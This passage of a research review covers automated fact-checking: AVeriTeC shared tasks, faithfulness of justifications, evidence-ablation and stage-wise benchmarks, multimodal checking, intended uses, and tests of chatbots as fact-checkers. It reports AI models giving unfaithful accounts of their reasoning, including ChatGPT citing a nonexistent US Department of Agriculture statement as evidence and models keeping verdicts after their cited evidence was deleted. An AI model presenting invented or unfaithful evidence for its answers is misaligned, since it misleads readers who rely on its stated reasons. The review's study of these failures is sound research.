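There are also reasons to be cautious about the 63%. The organisers gave teams a collection of web pages for each claim, and some collections included human fact-checks of the same claim. The evidence score had almost no correlation with human ratings of the evidence, at 0.12 or less on every measure. One system's evidence scored well because its wording was similar to the reference, even though its numbers were different. The ranking of the teams was more reliable, since human ratings of a small sample put them in roughly the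 same order.

In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) required entrants to the second competition to use open models that ran on one graphics processor and took at most a minute per claim on average. They wanted systems that other researchers could reproduce and fact-checking organisations could afford. Seven teams entered, and CTU AIC won with a score of 33.17%.

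This does not mean that systems had become half as good, because the claims were new, the models were smaller and the evidence score had changed. An LLM now split the annotators' evidence into single facts and counted how many the system's evidence supported, a method that agrees better with human judgement. The new test set was even less useful for measuring performance on misleading claims, as only 1.7% of its 1,000 claims had the conflicting label.

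*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reports 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC's development set, using live web search and a model with only 4 billion parameters. This figure includes correct verdicts even when the evidence was inadequate. On the same measure, the winner of the 2024 competition scored 72.4%, and always answering "refuted" would score 61%. The competitions have since moved beyond text, with *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026).

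### Explaining the verdict

The AVeriTeC dataset includes written justifications, but the 2024 competition did not require them, and the 2025 competition scored only evidence and verdicts. Justification has therefore been tested less than the rest of the framework, even though Guo and colleagues consider it essential for convincing readers.

Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos argue that simply calling a claim false often fails to persuade people and can "backfire" by strengthening their belief in it. They cite a 2012 paper for this, but later experiments have rarely reproduced the backfire effect, so this part of the argument is weak. The case for justifying verdicts does not depend on it, though, because a reader who sees only "refuted" cannot check the reasoning.

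The survey's preprint refers to four strategies for producing justifications but describes only three. Its later section on methods also covers three.

The first highlights the words in the evidence with the highest attention weights, which are numbers inside a neural network that affect how much each word contributes to its calculations. However, researchers found that removing highly weighted words sometimes didn't change the prediction, and that some words with low weights were crucial. Highlighted words are also hard for non-experts to interpret.

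The second strategy is to reason with explicit logical rules. For example, if a person was born in a city and that city is in a country, then the person was born in that country. A reader can check each step, but gaps in the knowledge base and its rigid format limit which claims the method can verify.

Generated text, the third strategy, is closest to what a journalist writes. Some systems select sentences from existing text and others write new ones. Either kind may give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its verdict, and systems that write new text can also make up facts. One system in the survey needed a published fact-check of the claim as input, which would not exist for a new claim.

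A justification can fail by being hard to understand (poor readability), unconvincing (poor plausibility) or inaccurate about the model's actual reasoning (poor faithfulness). LLMs have greatly reduced the first two problems, but fluent text can hide a lack of faithfulness. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested ChatGPT on a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens, it correctly answered "supported", but as evidence it quoted figures from a US Department of Agriculture statement that did not exist.

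People are poor judges of faithfulness because an unfaithful explanation can be just as plausible as a faithful one. Comparing a model's justification with a human-written one doesn't measure faithfulness either, since the human-written one isn't based on the model's reasoning. Guo and colleagues called faithfulness a significant unaddressed challenge and pointed to tests from other areas of NLP, such as removing parts of the input to see whether the prediction changes.

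### Whether verdicts depend on the evidence

One simple way to test how much evidence helps a model is to remove it all. Putta and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right on 53.2% of AVeriTeC's development claims with no evidence and 74.6% with web search. But the search often returned the fact-checks the dataset is based on, and much of the gain may have come from finding those published verdicts. The comparison also can't show whether a particular verdict depended on the evidence the model cited for it.

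Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this more directly. A model reads a claim and a set of sentences, gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, four times in all. A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the relevant sentences are gone. On FEVER claims, several models often kept their verdicts:

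| Model | Accuracy with all sentences | Share of that accuracy left after one deletion | Share left after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL training | 96% | 1% | 0% |

A low figure in the last two columns means that the verdicts depended on the evidence. The result after the first deletion is inconclusive, because the remaining sentences may still support the verdict. They are less likely to do so after four deletions, yet Llama kept about a third of its original accuracy. Deng and colleagues conclude that current LLMs rely more on memory than on the evidence provided. That conclusion is too strong for Gemini, which had almost entirely stopped giving verdicts by the end. All the models they tested are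 also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of a task, made Llama more accurate but far less dependent on evidence. This is probably partly because the researchers excluded claims labelled "not enough information", so the model had no examples of when to withhold a verdict. Their alternative, REAL, uses each claim twice, once with all the sentences and once without the ones that settle it. In the second case, the correct answer is "not enough information".

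REAL worked almost perfectly on FEVER, the dataset it was trained on, and the effect largely carried over to claims about science, COVID-19 and the climate. But on climate claims with all the evidence present, it was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning (74.9% compared with 84.5%). Some of the ordinary model's extra correct answers may have come from memory. A reader who only wants the right answer might prefer the ordinary model, but a fact-checker who has to publish the reasons would have more use for one that gives no verdict when its evidence is missing.

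## How researchers have used, extended and criticised the survey

By early June 2026, the survey had 363 citations in OpenAlex, a free index of academic publications: 26 from 2022, 70 from 2023, 91 from 2024, 128 from 2025 and 48 from 2026. The 2026 figure is slightly behind the pace of 2025, but indexes often add recent papers late. Totals vary between indexes because they cover different documents and don't all combine citations of a preprint with citations of the published article. Google Scholar, for example, includes more theses and preprints than OpenAlex.

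A citation count gives a passing mention the same weight as real use. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) first cites the survey just to show that the field has grown. It later takes its data from the survey's online repository and criticises the survey on two points, but it still adds only one to the total. The count can also miss indirect influence. *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2025) describes fact-checking as a three-stage process and credits a later survey that had adapted the 2022 survey's framework.

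### Testing models stage by stage

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, cite the survey for its three stages and build an experiment around them. They object that most tests of LLMs as fact-checkers score only the verdict. Their test, FactArena, covers 16 LLMs and 400 claims from FEVEROUS and a similar dataset, HOVER.

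Each model splits a claim into smaller ones. It then receives the title and snippet of the top Google result for the original claim, lists the relevant facts, and writes a justification and a verdict. Four LLMs compare two models' work at a time, but never judge their own. About 13,000 of these comparisons produce Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Model | Overall rank | Overall rating | Verdict accuracy |
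|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 | 1320 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1128 | 55.1% |
| o4-mini | 3 | 1108 | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 1084 | 66.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12 | 920 | 60.9% |

Lin and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy but ranked only fourth overall. This is weak evidence that accuracy and overall rank differ, because each model checked only about 200 to 245 claims, so Gemini's lead over o3 amounts to three or four claims. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick are stronger evidence. DeepSeek-R1 ranked second overall although its accuracy was 11 points below Gemini's, while Llama was fifth in accuracy and twelfth overall. The judges can therefore rate a model's work highly even when it gets many verdicts wrong.

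The judges' preferences are only a rough guide to quality. In a sample of 100 comparisons, their joint vote matched human experts' choice 75% of the time. They scored justifications for helpfulness, informativeness, soundness and readability, none of which measures faithfulness.

FactArena's stages also differ from the survey's. It has no claim detection, since Lin and colleagues choose the claims in advance, and the stage they call "claim extraction" splits a claim into parts. Every model gets the same search result, so the retrieval stage tests how well a model selects and summarises facts more than how well it searches.

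Lin and colleagues also had o4-mini rewrite the 85 claims that every model had judged correctly. Reversing the meaning of these claims cut average accuracy from 100% to 68%, and further rewriting reduced it more. Lin and colleagues suggest that some models may have seen the original claims in training. But some of the rewritten claims are poor tests. One states that the footballer Peter Schmeichel was named the world's best goalkeeper in 1992 and 1993, but that people still debate whether those years were the peak of his career. Its label is "refuted", although the award is real and the rest is almost too vague to check. The rankings are also out of date, since the models are all from 2025 or earlier.

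### Images, audio and video

The survey deals mostly with text. Its three authors joined three other researchers to extend the framework in *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2023). They examined 9,255 real claims gathered for AVeriTeC and found that 28.68% included images, video or audio, or required them for checking. Images accounted for most of these (20.07% of all claims). According to a 2024 figure cited by Braun and colleagues, about 80% of the claims that professionals check involve more than text. The two studies probably collected and counted claims differently, but even by the lower figure, more than a quarter of claims are beyond what a text-only system can handle.

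Akhtar and colleagues add claim extraction to the first stage. The claim in a video may be in the speech, the on-screen text or the combination of footage and caption, so a system has to identify the claim before checking it.

They also divide verdict prediction into three tasks. The first is to decide whether somebody has manipulated the material, either with AI or with a simple edit such as changing a video's speed. The second is to decide whether genuine material appears out of context, such as an old photograph with a caption about a new event. The third is the usual task of deciding whether the claim is true. These need separate answers because somebody may, for example, add a doctored photograph to a true claim to make it more convincing.

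Guo and colleagues defined evidence as information beyond the claim itself. In their extension of the survey, Akhtar and colleagues broaden this definition to cover the many audio and video systems that look only for signs of manipulation in the recording, which they count as using the claim as its own evidence. A reverse image search fits the original definition better because it finds earlier appearances of a picture.

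Checking for manipulation has become more important since then. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the organisation checks.

Braun and colleagues built DEFAME, a system that handles images in both the claim and the evidence. It can search the web, search for images, run a reverse image search and estimate the country where a photograph was taken. To test it, they assembled ClaimReview2024+, a dataset of 300 claims, 140 of them with images. The claims come from fact-checks published between November 2023 and January 2025, after the training cutoff of GPT-4o, the main model they used.

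DEFAME was right on 69.7% of these claims with GPT-4o, but on only 47.7% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 43%. On AVeriTeC, the two versions were less than two points apart. The smaller model may have done poorly on the images, which AVeriTeC does not have, or on claims too recent to be in its training data. The dataset is now less useful because newer models may have been trained on these claims and their fact-checks.

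### Who would use the technology

The most detailed criticism of the field comes from Ousidhoum and two of the survey's co-authors, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos. They read the introductions of the 100 most-cited papers in the survey's repository to find out who would use the technology, how and why. They judged 56% of the papers to be vague about this. In 31%, a system would identify misinformation, but the paper did not explain what would happen next. Another 19% offered a tool against misinformation without describing any use for it, and 14% left it unclear whether the system would assist fact-checkers or replace them. A paper could fall into more than one group. Their examples of vagueness include the paper that introduced FEVER, which Vlachos co-wrote.

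Even the clear proposals often had technical gaps. Of the papers that aimed to replace human fact-checkers, 81% relied on classifying claims and only 31% included evidence retrieval. Guo and colleagues valued justifications as a way to convince readers, but only about 6% of the proposals that included justifications mentioned who would use the system, and all of those named professional journalists.

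Schlichtkrull and colleagues also criticise surveys, including that of Guo et al., for overlooking knowledge curation, which is the use of verification software to keep errors out of knowledge bases and reference works such as Wikipedia. The criticism is correct, but the omission is fairly small because only 7% of the papers proposed this use. It still matters for the framework, because an editor who wants to check every new entry has little need for a stage that selects check-worthy claims.

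They also object that researchers treat evidence as a cure for inaccurate predictions, citing the survey as an example. They argue that even credible evidence can mislead. Users may accept a source as relevant just because the system ranked it highly, or be swayed by a long list of documents that all repeat one original source. Prejudiced readers may also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence. These are good points, but the survey is not the best target, since it calls the choice of trustworthy sources a fundamental issue.

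Highly cited papers tend to be old, so *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum et al., 2025) repeated the analysis on 102 papers from 2023 and 2024. Schlichtkrull and Vlachos were again among the researchers, but this time an LLM-based system did the labelling.

| Feature of the paper | Highly cited papers | Papers from 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Aims to automate fact-checking fully | 22.0% | 7.8% |
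| Aims to assist human fact-checkers | 18.0% | 27.5% |
| Would identify claims for human review | 36.0% | 55.9% |
| Would generate justifications | 9.0% | 21.6% |

Chamoun and colleagues conclude that researchers are moving from trying to replace fact-checkers to trying to help them. They also find that papers have become vaguer, particularly about whether a system would assist fact-checkers or replace them. This finding is less certain because their software sometimes labelled papers as vague by default. When they tested the software on fact-checking papers that people had labelled, about 76% of the papers it marked as vague had also been labelled vague by people. The shift away from full automation is large enough that labelling errors probably don't explain all of it, but the comparison still mixes human labels with automatic ones.

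### Warning people in advance

Nearly all automated fact-checking is debunking, which starts after a falsehood has begun to spread. Guo and colleagues suggested that NLP could also support prebunking, a use that most of the field had ignored. Prebunking warns people before they encounter a falsehood. Software might detect a false story early and help write the warning, or act as the opponent in a game that teaches players how people create misinformation.

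They also stated that research had shown prebunking to be more effective than debunking. That claim was already doubtful in 2021. In *Timing Matters When Correcting Fake News* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed people news headlines and labelled them true or false before, during or after reading. A week later, labels shown after reading had reduced mistakes in judging whether the headlines were true by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for labels shown during reading and 5.7% for labels shown before.

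A short label is a weak form of prebunking, though, because it does not explain how a falsehood misleads. Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024) tested a fuller version on more than 5,000 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Some participants read a warning about common misleading tactics before they saw misinformation about climate change or COVID-19, while others read a correction afterwards. Both methods helped, but the corrections worked slightly better.

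The survey's claim therefore does not hold in general. Prebunking still has a practical advantage, since one warning about a tactic can apply to many claims, including ones no fact-checker has seen.

### Whether the stages are still separate

The survey describes a usual pipeline in which a system finishes its search before it starts on the verdict. *FIRE* (2024) combines these steps in a loop. Given a claim, an LLM either gives a verdict or, if it is uncertain, runs a search and then makes the same choice again with the results. Accuracy improved only slightly, but spending fell by a factor of 7.6 on the LLM and 16.5 on searches. Part of this saving comes from letting the model answer from memory when it is confident, and Guo and colleagues had objected to verdicts that rest on memory alone.

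In DEFAME's longer loop, the model plans which tools to use, runs them, summarises the results and discusses what they imply for the claim. If it judges the information insufficient, it returns to planning, for up to three rounds in total. Once it reaches a verdict or runs out of rounds, it writes a short justification with links to the evidence.

Searching in a loop does not necessarily produce better verdicts. Usmanova and colleagues tested a system modelled on FIRE, using the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the same small samples as in their comparison of retrieved and gold evidence. On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose from 38.1% with a single search to 47.6% with the loop, or six more correct verdicts out of 63. On ClimateCheck, it fell from 60.0% to 56.4%, or two fewer out of 55. On both datasets, accuracy with the loop was still far below accuracy with gold evidence.

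Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval quality limits even a system that can search again. But the model triggered a second search for only about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims and a third of the ClimateCheck claims. It may often have given a verdict too early, which would be a failure of judgement as well as retrieval. These failures are hard to separate in such a system because the same model gives the verdict and decides when the evidence is sufficient.

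The survey's stages are therefore still useful names for the tasks a system has to do, even if systems no longer do them in that order. Guo and colleagues had partly allowed for this by grouping retrieval and verification as factual verification. Some newer reviews use a different structure. *Hallucination to Truth* organises 64 studies by five questions, on evaluation metrics, hallucinations, datasets, prompting and fine-tuning, and the use of retrieved evidence. This structure suits the field because researchers increasingly check LLM output as well as politicians' claims.

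### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot whether something is true instead of using a specialised system. The user does the claim detection by choosing what to ask, and the chatbot does the remaining steps in one reply. Two tests from late August 2026 give different impressions of how well this works.

Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. Several models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on these subjects. The errors made after publication are more worrying because a correction was available by then.

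Two days later, Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported better results from a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The test used questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked these stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

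The choice of falsehoods may explain much of the difference. State propaganda often repeats themes that journalists have already covered, whereas a new fake image may have little written about it. The standards also differed. Full Fact reported that chatbots made errors, while NPR and NewsGuard compared them with search engines, and a chatbot can be better than a page of search results but still too unreliable to replace a fact-checker.

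A longer test, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, also had mixed results. Full Fact staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. However, some chatbots presented outdated information as current and cited sources inconsistently. Several also gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ among the four UK nations, so a reader in Scotland could receive an answer that was true only in England.
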